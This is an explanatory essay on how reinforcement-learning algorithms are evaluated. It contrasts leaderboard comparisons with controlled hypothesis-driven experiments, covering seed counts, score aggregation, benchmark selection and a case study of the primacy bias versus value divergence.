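# Hypothesis-driven and benchmark-driven experiments on reinforcement-learning algorithms

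## What a benchmark comparison shows and what a mechanistic claim adds

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have used it to train programs to play Atari games and Go, steer balloons through the stratosphere and, more recently, answer questions in plain language. Most work on RL methods is experimental, and there are two main kinds of experiment. A benchmark comparison ranks methods by the reward they collect on a shared set of tasks. A hypothesis-driven experiment tests a claim about how or when a method works, usually by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Benchmark comparisons are far more common. They can show that one method scored higher than another but rarely show why, which makes it hard to predict what will happen on a task nobody has tried.

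### Agents, policies and algorithms

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a long handbook on running RL experiments, begins with a gridworld, a board of squares through which a program must find its way to a goal. The program is called the agent, and the board and its rules are the environment. The state is the agent's current square, and the actions are typically moves up, down, left and right. After each action, the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, which in this example is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent starts again.

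The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ a little below 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99 and a single reward at the end, the return is roughly 0.99 raised to the number of steps. An agent that finds the goal by chance after 200 steps gets about 0.13. Patterson and colleagues' trained agent eventually reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps, for a return of about 0.84 to 0.86, which is close to the best possible in that maze.

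A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy's value function gives the return the agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows the policy. Squares closer to the goal have higher values. Many RL methods estimate these values and then steer the agent towards the squares where they are highest.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) defines a learning algorithm as a process that receives an environment it can interact with and produces a policy. Two runs of the same algorithm generally produce different policies. The agents may start with different random settings in their neural networks, and they then meet different streams of experience because chance affects their actions and often the environment. The seed is the number that fixes this randomness for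 a given run. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to a single laboratory rat and an algorithm (with all its settings chosen) to a subspecies of rat. One run is too little evidence to describe an algorithm, just as watching one rat run a maze once is too little to describe its subspecies.

A claim about an algorithm needs different evidence from a claim about one trained policy. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, the deep Q-network algorithm known for its 2015 results on Atari games. The task was Mountain Car, a small problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and each step subtracts a point from the return. Most agents ended with a return near −450, but some ended near −250. A researcher who saw only one of the better runs could describe that policy accurately but would badly overestimate how well DQN usually does on this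 task. The average return, about −425, wasn't typical of individual agents either.

One run can be enough to show that something is possible. In the 1990s, the backgammon program TD-Gammon showed that RL could produce a strong player, and one such player was sufficient evidence. Some claims about mechanisms can also be tested on a single trained agent, while others need several runs. If the claim is "This agent finds the goal by following the left-hand wall", an experimenter can test it on that agent's policy alone by moving the wall. Testing "This change to the learning rule makes agents explore more" takes repeated runs with different seeds, because the claim is about an algorithm.

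### The standard paper

A typical RL paper proposes a new algorithm and shows that it beats existing ones on benchmark problems. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) calls this the field's standard protocol. The benchmark might be the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of around 60 Atari games. The researchers tune the algorithm's settings, run the best version with several random seeds, rescale each game's score against a human player's, and average over the games. A leaderboard is a published table of such rankings that is updated as new results arrive.

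*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes the question behind a benchmark comparison as whether algorithm X can "outperform other algorithms on tasks A, B, and C". The answer is useful to someone who has to pick an algorithm for task A. But a paper reporting such a comparison goes wrong if it also treats the higher return as evidence for an explanation of why the algorithm did well.

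In an invented example, an agent must cross an empty nine-by-nine grid from one corner to the opposite corner, sixteen moves away. An agent that picks its early moves at random tends to stay near the start and seldom reaches the goal in the time allowed, so it has little reward to learn from. Two research groups propose fixes. Group A adds an exploration bonus, a small extra reward for entering squares that the agent has rarely visited. Group B makes the agent walk in a straight line until it hits a wall, pick a new direction at random, and repeat this until it first finds the goal. After that, both agents learn from the reward in the same way. Both end up reaching the goal in sixteen moves on every seed, so they tie on a leaderboard, well above the old method.

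Group B's method does not explore better, though both groups will be tempted to write that theirs does. Group B's agent starts in a corner and turns only when a wall blocks its way, so it never leaves the edge of the room. It sees 32 of the 81 squares and succeeds because the goal is on one of them. If the goal were in the centre, group A's agent should still find it, but group B's agent would circle the edge indefinitely.

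Group A needs a mechanistic claim, a statement of the causal steps by which the method produces its effect. It might claim that the bonus makes rarely visited squares worth entering, so the agent spreads its visits over the whole room. The agent then reaches the goal early, wherever the goal lies, and has a reward to learn from while there is still time to learn. This claim predicts what will happen when the goal moves, and also where the agent spends its time, which the return doesn't measure. Any of these steps could be wrong.

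The bonus may instead help only because any extra reward makes the learning rule start updating, regardless of how rare the squares are. Both explanations predict the same high return in the original room, so running the original comparison on ten more seeds would not separate them. Group A could separate them by giving the same amount of bonus on randomly chosen squares and checking whether the advantage remains.

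*Scientific Experiments in Reinforcement Learning*, a one-page opinion piece by Jordan, describes a similar case with a real algorithm, Categorical DQN. This 2017 method estimates the whole distribution of possible returns, whereas DQN estimates only their average. The original paper presented it as a better way to approximate value functions, but its only experiments were performance comparisons. Because of these scores, other researchers developed further ways of approximating the distribution. Later experiments suggested that the distributional estimate helped only when a neural network did the learning, and that it helped by giving the network a richer set of features during training, not by representing the values themselves any better. The 2017 scores could have been accurate, but they were compatible with both explanations, and researchers worked for a while from the wrong one.

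In a small experiment, Jordan and colleagues tested whether exploration methods improve the policy everywhere or only in the states that the agent visits often. They used a gridworld of four connected rooms with two goals, a nearby one worth 5 and a more distant one worth 10. A benchmark would report the return from the start square, which depends almost entirely on the squares along the agent's usual route. To assess the policy everywhere, they also computed the distance between each agent's value function and the best attainable one, over all states, in 100 runs per method. Methods that begin episodes in rarely visited squares improved the policy over a larger part of the gridworld. None of the methods came close to the best value function, which surprised the experimenters and left them with a new question, possibly about the size of the learning steps.

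### Hooker's argument

The case against relying on competitions between algorithms predates deep RL. J. N. Hooker made it in research on search heuristics, particularly those for the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether the variables in a set of logical formulas can be assigned true or false so that every formula is true. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) complained that most experiments on such algorithms "resemble track meets". A researcher compares a new idea with known algorithms on standard problems, publishes it if it wins and abandons it if it loses. Hooker called this competitive testing. The alternative was controlled experimentation, which Hooker called scientific testing, admitting that the name was deliberately flattering.

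Part of the complaint is that competitors pack their programs with every clever device they can think of. Any two programs therefore differ in many ways at once, and when one wins, it is usually impossible to tell which device was responsible. Hooker compared the practice to a structural engineering that consisted only of competitions between whole bridges. The same problem is easy to find in RL. Castro points to work in which replacing DQN's original optimiser (the routine that adjusts the network's weights) with a newer one brought significant improvements. If a paper adds a new idea to DQN and also uses the newer optimiser, its gain has at least two possible causes.

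The choice of benchmark problems is another difficulty. Problems tend to enter the literature in papers that report a new algorithm, and those papers would not have appeared unless the algorithm did well on most of the problems. Problems that existing algorithms handle well are therefore more likely to become standard. A new algorithm with different strengths then does poorly on the standard problems, and its inventors are less likely to publish it. Hooker added that this mutual selection of problems and algorithms doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith.

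Hooker's account of this process is plausible, but Hooker did not try to measure it, and it applies only partly to RL. Castro observes that professional designers made the Atari games to entertain people, so nobody chose their content to suit a learning algorithm. The second half of the loop still applies, because researchers spent a decade keeping the methods that scored well on those games. Castro too worries that performance-driven work has overfitted to academic benchmarks.

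Hooker also objected that researchers wasted many hours refining code and settings for competitive benchmarking, while the most informative trials, the quick ones run when deciding how to build an algorithm, were neither controlled nor published. Hooker proposed using benchmarks for development and controlled experiments for research, and took this approach in a study of branching rules for satisfiability solvers. Hooker also asked journals to publish studies of algorithms that fail miserably, provided that the failure teaches something.

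RL researchers later took up the distinction. Jordan and colleagues borrowed the term "scientific testing" from Hooker and added that returns in RL vary so much between seeds that even a trustworthy ranking can be unattainable. They would keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside the controlled setting. Castro gives benchmarks a larger role, arguing that they exist to advance science and that a well-understood one such as the Atari suite, examined game by game, is a good place to test hypotheses. This seems right. Researchers can rank algorithms in a gridworld or test a mechanism on Atari, so Hooker's distinction between research and development depends on the question and on whether the experiment controls enough to answer it, not on the type of environment.

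### How often researchers test mechanisms

Jordan and colleagues also searched the proceedings of NeurIPS 2022, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, for papers with "reinforcement learning" in the title or keywords. They found 188, excluded those whose main contribution was theoretical, and sorted the remaining 144 by the kinds of experiment each contained. A paper could fall into more than one category.

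| Kind of experiment | What counted | Papers (of 144) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark comparison | Compares the performance of at least two methods on one or more environments | 131 | 91% |
| Ablation | Varies settings or components of a method to see how performance changes | 73 | 51% |
| Hypothesis-driven experiment | Aims to further understanding of how an algorithm works | 51 | 35% |
| Qualitative example | Illustrates behaviour | 49 | 34% |

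The figures show some interest in mechanisms, since a third of the papers (51) had at least one hypothesis-driven experiment, meaning one aimed at understanding. Only 13 papers lacked a benchmark comparison, so at least 38 of those 51 had one as well. Explanatory experiments therefore usually accompany a benchmark comparison and much more rarely appear on their own.

The 35% figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from one conference in one year and the categories are not sharply defined. Jordan and colleagues classify experiments on an algorithm's settings as ablations in their survey, but elsewhere the same paper gives a test of sensitivity to a setting as an example of scientific testing. A stricter or looser reader could get a quite different number. The 91% figure is much more reliable because it is easy to see whether a paper compares two methods. There seems to be no comparable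 count of later proceedings, though in October 2025 Castro still described the field as putting performance ahead of understanding.

Reviewing rules have since changed. The Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) first met in 2024, with a review process built around whether a paper's evidence matches its claims, and accepted 115 papers, 40% of submissions. RLC (2025) requires a cover page listing each claimed contribution and tells reviewers to avoid objecting that a method is not state of the art or that the experiments include too few environments. One of its examples of a major error closely resembles the Categorical DQN case. In that example, the inventors of a method hope that it learns richer features and show that it scores higher, but never measure the features.

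Larger conferences have made smaller changes. NeurIPS (2026) introduced a category for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result, with a high bar for significance and originality. The reviewer guide of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, has said since at least 2024 that a valuable paper does not necessarily need state-of-the-art results. In robotics, the 2027 *Call for Papers* of Robotics: Science and Systems goes further. Reviewers will judge the hypothesis and method first, when the paper may still lack experiments, and the conference promises not to reject a paper for negative results. The first decisions are due on February 5, 2027, so there are none to examine yet.

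Such rules may not change what reviewers do. After its first year, RLC reported that many technical reviewers had clearly not read the instructions and had written their usual sort of review. The organisers read every review, asked for revisions and brought in replacements when reviewers did not revise, but they said this would not scale as the conference grew.

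## Deciding whether a benchmark can answer the question

A leaderboard is good evidence of which of the tested methods collects the most reward on the benchmark's tasks after a given amount of training. The scores don't show why that method did best, on which other tasks it would do worse than the others, or what a designer should try next.

Patterson and colleagues point out that a ranking also implies that readers should use the top algorithm if their environment is similar to those in the benchmark. But the scores don't show which environments count as similar. A win on Atari might carry over to any task with image input, or only to tasks with frequent rewards. Patterson and colleagues think researchers can almost never show that one algorithm is better than another in general, because nobody has defined the range of problems on which it would have to win.

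They expect knowledge of causes to apply more widely. Their example is the "deadly triad", three conditions that often make a common family of value-learning methods fail when they occur together. The conditions are that the agent updates its estimates from other estimates of its own, learns from actions that a different policy chose, and approximates values, for example with a neural network. An engineer can check a new problem for these conditions before running anything.

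*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of leaderboards for AI agents, advises evaluators to decide first what a score or ranking should mean, and then to identify which sources of uncertainty prevent that interpretation. More testing helps only if it reduces the uncertainty from one of those sources. In RL, they include the task weights, the random seeds, the choice of tasks and the length of training.

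### Making one number from many tasks

A point in one Atari game is not worth the same as a point in another, so researchers first put the scores on a common scale. The usual one for Atari is

$$s = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random player's score}}$$

A value of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a human games tester whom DQN's developers employed. The next step is a weighted average over the $n$ tasks:

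$$y = q_1 s_1 + q_2 s_2 + \dots + q_n s_n, \qquad q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n = 1$$

Suppose that method A is excellent at one task and mediocre at two others, while method B is decent at all three.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.633** | 0.580 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | **0.600** |

The last two columns have the same methods but different winners. A's lead over B is $0.3q_1 - 0.1(1 - q_1)$, or $0.4q_1 - 0.1$, so A comes first whenever $q_1$, the weight on task 1, is more than a quarter.

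A researcher can shift the weights by accident. If someone adds two slight variants of task 2 to the benchmark, task 1 becomes one of five equally weighted tasks, so it counts for only a fifth and B wins. Jordan and colleagues warned about such near-duplicates in 2020.

Using the median instead of the mean also puts B first, by 0.6 to 0.5. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) reports a real case in which the two measures rank algorithms differently. Korkmaz trained seven relatives of DQN on the Atari 100K benchmark, which allows each agent 100,000 steps, or just under two hours of play. The dueling network, a 2016 variant of DQN, had a higher median score than Categorical DQN (0.230 to 0.094) but a slightly lower mean (0.292 to 0.311). A few games with very high scores can raise a mean without affecting the median.

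Many papers now report the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This limits the influence of outliers, but it also discards the scores from tasks where a method fails worst. Jordan and colleagues kept the ordinary mean in their 2024 study partly because a user who needs a method to work everywhere should want the average to include its failures.

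How scores are scaled can also change which algorithm ranks higher. Some comparisons divide each score by that of a reference algorithm and average the ratios. Suppose algorithm A scores 20 and 10 on two games, and B scores 10 and 20. With A as the reference, A averages 1 and B averages (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25. With B as the reference, the averages are reversed, so the reference algorithm ranks lower in both cases. A geometric mean removes this particular problem because it gives both algorithms 1 with either reference.

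In 2020, Jordan and colleagues built on others' work to propose a way to compute the weights instead of having the researcher choose them. They treat the evaluation as a game in which one player picks an algorithm to get the highest score, and an opponent picks tasks and reference algorithms to keep that score low. The opponent's choices at the game's equilibrium become the weights. In the three-task example, the opponent would put at most a quarter of the weight on task 1, so A could not win just by excelling at that task. The drawback is that the weights depend on the scores, so noise in the scores makes the weights uncertain too.

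### How many runs a ranking takes

Even when researchers agree on the weights, they see only a sample of each method's runs. With equal weights, the gap between A and B in the example was 0.033. Jordan and colleagues (2024) investigated how many seeds researchers need to detect differences between real algorithms.

The experimenters used eight standard algorithms and 14 small environments. Six of the environments have continuous states, including Mountain Car and three versions of a pinball task. The other eight are very simple gridworlds and chains (rows of states that the agent moves along), and they make up more than half of the score if all environments are weighted equally. The experimenters ran each algorithm on each environment about 334,000 times, for a total of about 37 million runs, and treated the results as the ground truth.

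Then, to simulate research with less data, they drew 1,000 datasets from the stored runs at each of six sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per pair, and carried out a full evaluation on each dataset. Each evaluation included 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true scores in 95% of repetitions. They computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the runs in the dataset, with replacement, and recording how much the score varies. Because they knew the true scores, they could count how often the intervals missed them.

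At 100 seeds the intervals were still wide. Their average width was about 0.150 with equal weights and 0.183 with the game-based weights, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. The equal-weight interval extends roughly 0.075 either side of the estimate, more than twice the gap between A and B. Interval widths usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing the equal-weight interval to 0.05 would take roughly 900 seeds.

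With few seeds, intervals also missed the true scores too often. The paper is inconsistent about how many seeds make them reliable. In the text, the threshold is above 10 seeds for game-based weights and above 100 for equal weights. In the caption of the accompanying graph, it is at least 10 for game-based weights, 50 for equal weights, and 100 for a hybrid that uses game-based weights on the environments only. The paper generally advises against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds, but highly cited RL papers have used one, three or five. The low threshold for game-based weights is not much of an advantage, because those intervals are so wide that they rarely miss the true scores but also rarely separate two algorithms.

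To see whether an evaluation could find the best algorithm, Jordan and colleagues counted how many algorithms had intervals overlapping the leader's. Three algorithms with well-separated scores were fairly easy to tell apart, but the top three were much harder. Using more environments helped. Identifying the best algorithm could generally take hundreds or thousands of seeds, and 1,000 or more with game-based weights, unless one algorithm dominated in every environment.

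The number of runs is 8 × 14 × the number of seeds. The times below assume a single processor core.

| Seeds per pair | Runs | If a run takes a minute | If a run takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 560 | 9 hours | 23 days |
| 100 | 11,200 | 8 days | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 112,000 | 11 weeks | 13 years |

A cluster with 1,000 cores would finish the 11,200 hour-long runs in about half a day, but few university groups have one to themselves. The table also leaves out tuning, because the algorithms in this study came with fixed rules that determined their settings.

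These seed counts come from one set of algorithms and a demanding test. Patterson and colleagues note that checking whether two intervals overlap is a weak way to detect a difference, and that comparing two methods on matched seeds can find the same gap with fewer runs. But bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow, so Jordan and colleagues regard their seed counts as a lower bound. The figure for another benchmark could be quite different, but five seeds seem too few to rank eight similar methods. Testing one targeted hypothesis may take far fewer runs than a ranking. Jordan and colleagues suggest that researchers who can run only a few seeds present their results as demonstrations of possible outcomes.

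### Which games, and for how long

Running more seeds gives a better estimate of how algorithms rank on the chosen tasks, but it can't correct for the choice of tasks. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a 2018 algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN, on different subsets of the Atari games. Which algorithm ranked higher depended on the subset. Researchers often run only some of the games to save computing, and they don't all pick the same ones. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier results on 57 Atari games. On 15 of the games, the agents' order was far from the overall one, and a benchmark that gave too much weight to any of those games could hide the overall ranking.

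The Atari 100K benchmark uses a subset of the Atari games. Korkmaz objects to how its creators chose the subset, because they favoured games on which either their own new algorithm or Rainbow did well. So the selection effect that Hooker described applies to this subset, even if it doesn't apply to the games themselves.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a subset of a benchmark produces a different winner from the full suite. The study compared ten algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour instead of from their own trial and error, and tuned each one separately on every dataset it could handle. An imitation method called ACT came first on the full suite of 57 continuous-control datasets, which cover tasks such as simulated robot movement. Across thousands of random subsets, a different method won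 24.7% of the time with 10 datasets, 20.8% with 15, 15.5% with 20 and about 10% with 25. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a subset of 25 contains nearly half of the suite it is compared with. The error rate for a new set of tasks could therefore be higher.

Omi and colleagues also searched 8,000 of these subsets and found, for each of three algorithms, subsets of 10 to 12 datasets on which that algorithm clearly won. A well-known earlier paper had used 12 datasets for its continuous-control tests, so a researcher could pick a benchmark of normal size that favors their own algorithm.

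Omi and colleagues also grouped the datasets by the source of their recordings, such as people, scripted controllers or trained RL agents. They measured how closely the algorithm rankings agreed between groups, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). The average agreement was about 0.17, lower than the 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes, so the source of the data seems to affect which algorithm does best. Finding out how would take an experiment that varies the source and keeps the task fixed.

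Training time can also reverse the ranking of algorithms. Castro lists Atari experiments ranging from 400,000 screen frames (the 100K benchmark) to 200 million frames (about 38 days of play). Korkmaz ran algorithms at both extremes. Methods that learn a whole distribution of returns, such as Categorical DQN, had become standard baselines because of their results in long runs. In short runs, the older dueling network did better than these methods on the median and on the weakest games, but not on the mean (see the earlier figures).

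Korkmaz offers a theoretical reason why such a reversal can happen. For a simple class of models, the reward that an agent loses over $K$ episodes, compared with the best policy, grows roughly as

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,I K$$

Here $d$ is the number of features in the model and $I$ is an approximation error that more data cannot remove. Take a small model with $d = 25$ and $I = 0.02$, and a large one with $d = 100$ and $I = 0.001$. After 10,000 episodes, the small model has lost about 3,500 and the large one 10,100. After 4 million episodes, the small model has lost 450,000 and the large one 240,000. The large model has more to learn at first, but its errors are smaller once it has learned. This mathematics applies to linear models, so it shows that a reversal can arise in this way, but not whether one does in deep networks playing Atari.

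Papers on short training runs used the algorithms that scored best in long runs as their baselines. The DrQ paper, which introduced an influential method, reported an 82% gain over a version of Rainbow. DrQ is built on the dueling network, and when Korkmaz compared it with that network, the gain was only 11%. A later re-run of DrQ scored below the dueling network.

Castro and Patterson et al. both say that the question should determine how long to train. If the claim is that a method learns quickly, short runs are appropriate, but it is still worth continuing some of them to see whether the method keeps improving.

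A ranking can also reflect how much effort the researchers put into tuning each method. In 92% of the method-and-dataset pairs that Omi and colleagues examined, the choice of settings changed the score more than the choice of seed did. A paper can therefore report narrow intervals from many seeds without accounting for the main source of uncertainty, which is the choice of settings.

Patterson and colleagues repeated part of a well-known 2018 comparison in which an algorithm called SAC beat an older one, DDPG, on a simulated running task. They followed the published description, using 30 seeds instead of the original five, and got a lower average for SAC than the paper had reported. The original code had an option, not mentioned in the paper, to choose the first 10,000 actions at random, and switching it on brought the average back up. They then gave DDPG well-tuned settings too. With no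 random phase for either algorithm, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. The 2018 ranking was therefore due at least partly to the undocumented random phase and to poor tuning of DDPG.

### The case for benchmarks

Shared tasks let researchers check each other's claims, even if the first ranking is wrong. Other researchers could find the problems with DrQ and SAC because both papers had used public tasks. If each group had tested its method in its own environment, nobody could have compared the results, and the inflated gains might still be accepted.

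Broad benchmarks also make it harder to overstate a mechanism's importance, because they show how often it matters outside the environments built to test it. Researchers studying exploration had concentrated on a few Atari games where rewards are hard to find and exploration bonuses helped. According to Patterson and colleagues, this focus caused the field to miss that a much simpler rule, usually taking the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, did better across the whole Atari suite. The gridworld experiments described earlier could not have revealed this, because an experimenter who builds an environment to test a mechanism naturally builds one in which that mechanism matters.

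Moritz Hardt has made perhaps the most developed recent case for benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the usual complaints, such as that benchmarks narrow research and invite gaming. In a short article of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts them all but argues that benchmarks have worked anyway, because rankings replicate even where scores do not. The evidence comes from image recognition. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they retrained the important models on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

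Results from other systems give some support for this. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found across eight benchmarks that reducing the number of tasks affects rankings much less than absolute scores. But a ranking can be stable overall and still be unreliable near the top, or wherever two methods are close. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that for many neighbouring models, either order was nearly equally likely. Papers that propose a new RL algorithm usually compare it with close competitors, so they rely on the least reliable part of the ranking.

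Hardt also concedes that the stability seen with ImageNet does not extend to benchmarks that combine many different tasks, where adding weak models can change the order of the leaders. If a method earns a point for each rival it beats on each task, B beats A in the three-task example by two points to one. Suppose we then add two weak methods that score 0.7 on task 1 and 0.1 on the others. Both finish between A and B on task 1, so A earns three points there and B none. On each of the other tasks, B earns three points and A two. A now wins by seven points to six, though neither A nor B has changed. The Atari suite combines dozens of different games, so Hardt's best evidence only partly applies to it. This fits with the reversals that Castro and Omi and colleagues found.

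Mannor and Tamar (2023), in *Towards Deployable RL*, doubt that even a reliable ranking would be worth much. They observe that the best methods for Atari and for simulated robots have diverged, and that nobody knows how progress on either relates to practical value. Solving an RL benchmark usually produces nothing reusable, whereas features learned on ImageNet were useful in many other applications. They would replace benchmarks with "challenges", practical problems that a community tries to solve by any method, with progress measured in terms that matter to the people who have the problem. Results on these challenges would be better evidence of usefulness but worse evidence about algorithms, because the entries would differ in even more ways than the programs that Hooker complained about.

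A more modest use of benchmarks avoids most of these difficulties. Jordan and colleagues recommend benchmarks as a follow-up check after controlled experiments. A benchmark used only in this way supports a weaker claim, so weaker evidence is enough. Patterson and colleagues treat a benchmark mainly as a point of reference. They know that a simple older method learns a good policy for Mountain Car in about a dozen episodes, so when DQN takes much longer and ends up with a worse policy, they have something to investigate.

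Castro, who would also test hypotheses on Atari, agrees that the suite might have outlived its usefulness if the goal were just to play the games well. But as a research tool, it has advantages over a new environment. Reviewers know the games and can judge whether a result is surprising. The games differ in difficulty, in how often they give rewards and in what the player sees. Researchers have also built variants that hide part of the screen, describe it as a list of objects or accept continuous joystick movements, so an experimenter can change one feature of a familiar task. However, hidden settings in the software also affect scores.

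To use the suite this way, Castro would drop most aggregate scores and look at each game separately. If a method improves scores in some games but not others, the researcher should ask what the improved games have in common, whether earlier papers found the same pattern, and whether the pattern holds under different settings. For an exploration bonus, the gains should appear mainly in games where rewards are rare. If they were just as large in games that reward the player every few seconds, the bonus would probably be helping for some reason other than better exploration.

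## Stating a mechanism so that an experiment could refute it

A testable claim rules out at least one result that could realistically happen. Results from individual games, which Castro suggests examining, support a mechanism only if the researcher predicted beforehand which games should improve and which shouldn't, because a researcher can explain almost any pattern of wins and losses afterwards.

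### The procedure

The first step is to write out the causal chain from the design choice, through the change inside the agent, to the return. Group A's claim about its exploration bonus in the nine-by-nine room had this form. Each link needs its own evidence.

The researcher then names at least one rival explanation that would account for the same return and that a sceptical colleague might believe. For group A, the rival explanation was that any extra reward gets learning started.

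The next step is to find a prediction on which the two explanations differ. Most predictions don't distinguish between them, so group A needed a second agent that gets its bonus on randomly chosen squares.

Before running anything, the researcher writes down which result would count against the claim, preferably with a number. Group A might predict that its agent will first reach the goal in half the time the random-bonus agent takes, and agree to drop the claim if the saving is under 10%. A saving between 10% and 50% would leave the question open. It also helps to list the conditions for a fair test, such as both agents receiving the same total bonus, because otherwise the group can blame any disappointing result on the set-up.

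Hooker's study of branching rules is a compact example. One kind of satisfiability solver picks a variable, sets it to true, simplifies the formulas and continues with the smaller problem. If that leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and tries false. The branching rule decides which variable to pick and which value to try first. The study considered two explanations of why some rules work better than others. Good rules might work because they choose the branch most likely to contain a solution, or because they simplify the remaining problem as much as possible.

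Mathematical models of each explanation predicted which rules would lead to shorter searches. Experiments soundly refuted the first explanation's predictions and were consistent with the second's. The solvers were kept plain so that the effect of the rule would be visible, and they were slower than the best published ones. Hooker remarked that by conventional norms the study contributed nothing. The refutation of the first explanation is more conclusive than the support for the second, because a third explanation might make the same predictions as the second.

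### The primacy bias

A dispute about why some RL agents stop learning shows that neural networks make all this harder. These agents use algorithms such as SAC, which store past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. SAC has an actor, a network that chooses actions, and a critic, a network that estimates the value $Q(s, a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. New experience is often hard to collect, so researchers would like to update the networks many times for each new sample. But agents trained this way often do worse, and some hardly learn at all.

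*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) attributes poor learning to overfitting on early experience. In its account, many updates on a small amount of early data cause the overfitting, and the network then can't make use of later data. The resulting poor policy collects poor experience, which makes recovery harder still.

Their most striking evidence came from a test they called heavy priming. They let SAC collect 100 samples on quadruped-run, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to run, then updated it 100,000 times on those samples before resuming normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new samples.

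In another experiment, they trained an agent with nine updates per step. It performed poorly, but a freshly initialised agent given its stored experience learned quickly, so the data were good enough and the problem was in the old networks. They proposed periodically resetting some or all of the networks' weights while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised SAC's interquartile mean return from 501 to 656.

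All of this is good evidence that something goes wrong inside the networks and that resets help, but much weaker evidence that the problem is overfitting.

### A rival explanation

The critic learns by moving its estimate for each stored action towards a target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward that followed, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the current policy would choose there. The agent may never have tried $a'$ in $s'$. In that case, if the critic overestimates its value, nothing in the buffer corrects the error, which then enters the target for an action the agent did try.

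Suppose the critic estimates the value of an untried action at 120, far above its true value. With a reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the target for the stored action is 0.5 + 0.99 × 120 = 119.3. Raising the stored action's estimate usually also raises the estimates for similar actions. If the untried action's estimate ends up 5% above the stored action's, it is now about 125, which raises the next target. If this gap recurs each round, the estimates grow by about 4% per round, or almost fiftyfold in 100 rounds. If the two estimates instead stayed level, the discount would gradually shrink the error.

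*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) argued that value divergence, in which the critic's value estimates explode, caused much of the failure. A freshly initialised critic has no exploded values, so this explanation also predicts that a new agent will learn from the old data and that resets will help. Both explanations make the same predictions here, so repeating either experiment wouldn't show which explanation is right.

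The two explanations lead to different predictions about data the agent has already seen. A network that has overfitted should be accurate on its training examples but inaccurate on other examples. If the value estimates have diverged, they should be far off even on the training examples.

It would normally be hard to say how wrong, because nobody knows the true values. But rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible value is therefore

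$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

A more precise check compares the value estimates with the reward the agent earns. An agent that earns 600 over an episode of 1,000 steps gets about 0.6 per step, so its values should average about 60. SAC also rewards the agent for acting unpredictably, which shifts these figures. That bonus could explain an estimate of 105, but probably not one in the thousands.

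### What the priming test showed

Hussing and colleagues repeated the priming test on Finger-spin, a simple task in which a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 random samples and updated SAC on them 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 times, with five seeds for each setting. The critic's estimates for the stored actions were reasonable at first but then diverged drastically. Runs with more priming had larger estimates and lower returns.

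The same thing happened in ordinary training. On humanoid-run, with 32 updates per step, the estimates for stored actions diverged in runs with different seeds, and the critic's training error became very large, whereas an overfitted network should have a small training error. The divergence also began at arbitrary times, which is hard to explain if the cause is early experience.

Finger-spin agents did eventually learn after priming, though slowly, and some runs got stuck. Hussing and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier finding that the damage was permanent, but they used an easier task and ten times as many samples. The size of the value estimates is better evidence against overfitting. Nikishin and colleagues had themselves published a graph of a critic severely overestimating values on a task called walker-stand, but they treated this as a separate fault that resets happened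 to fix.

Hussing and colleagues also tested earlier links in their causal chain. If untried actions start the divergence, keeping the policy close to actions in the buffer should reduce it. When they added a penalty to do this during priming, the divergence became much smaller but did not disappear.

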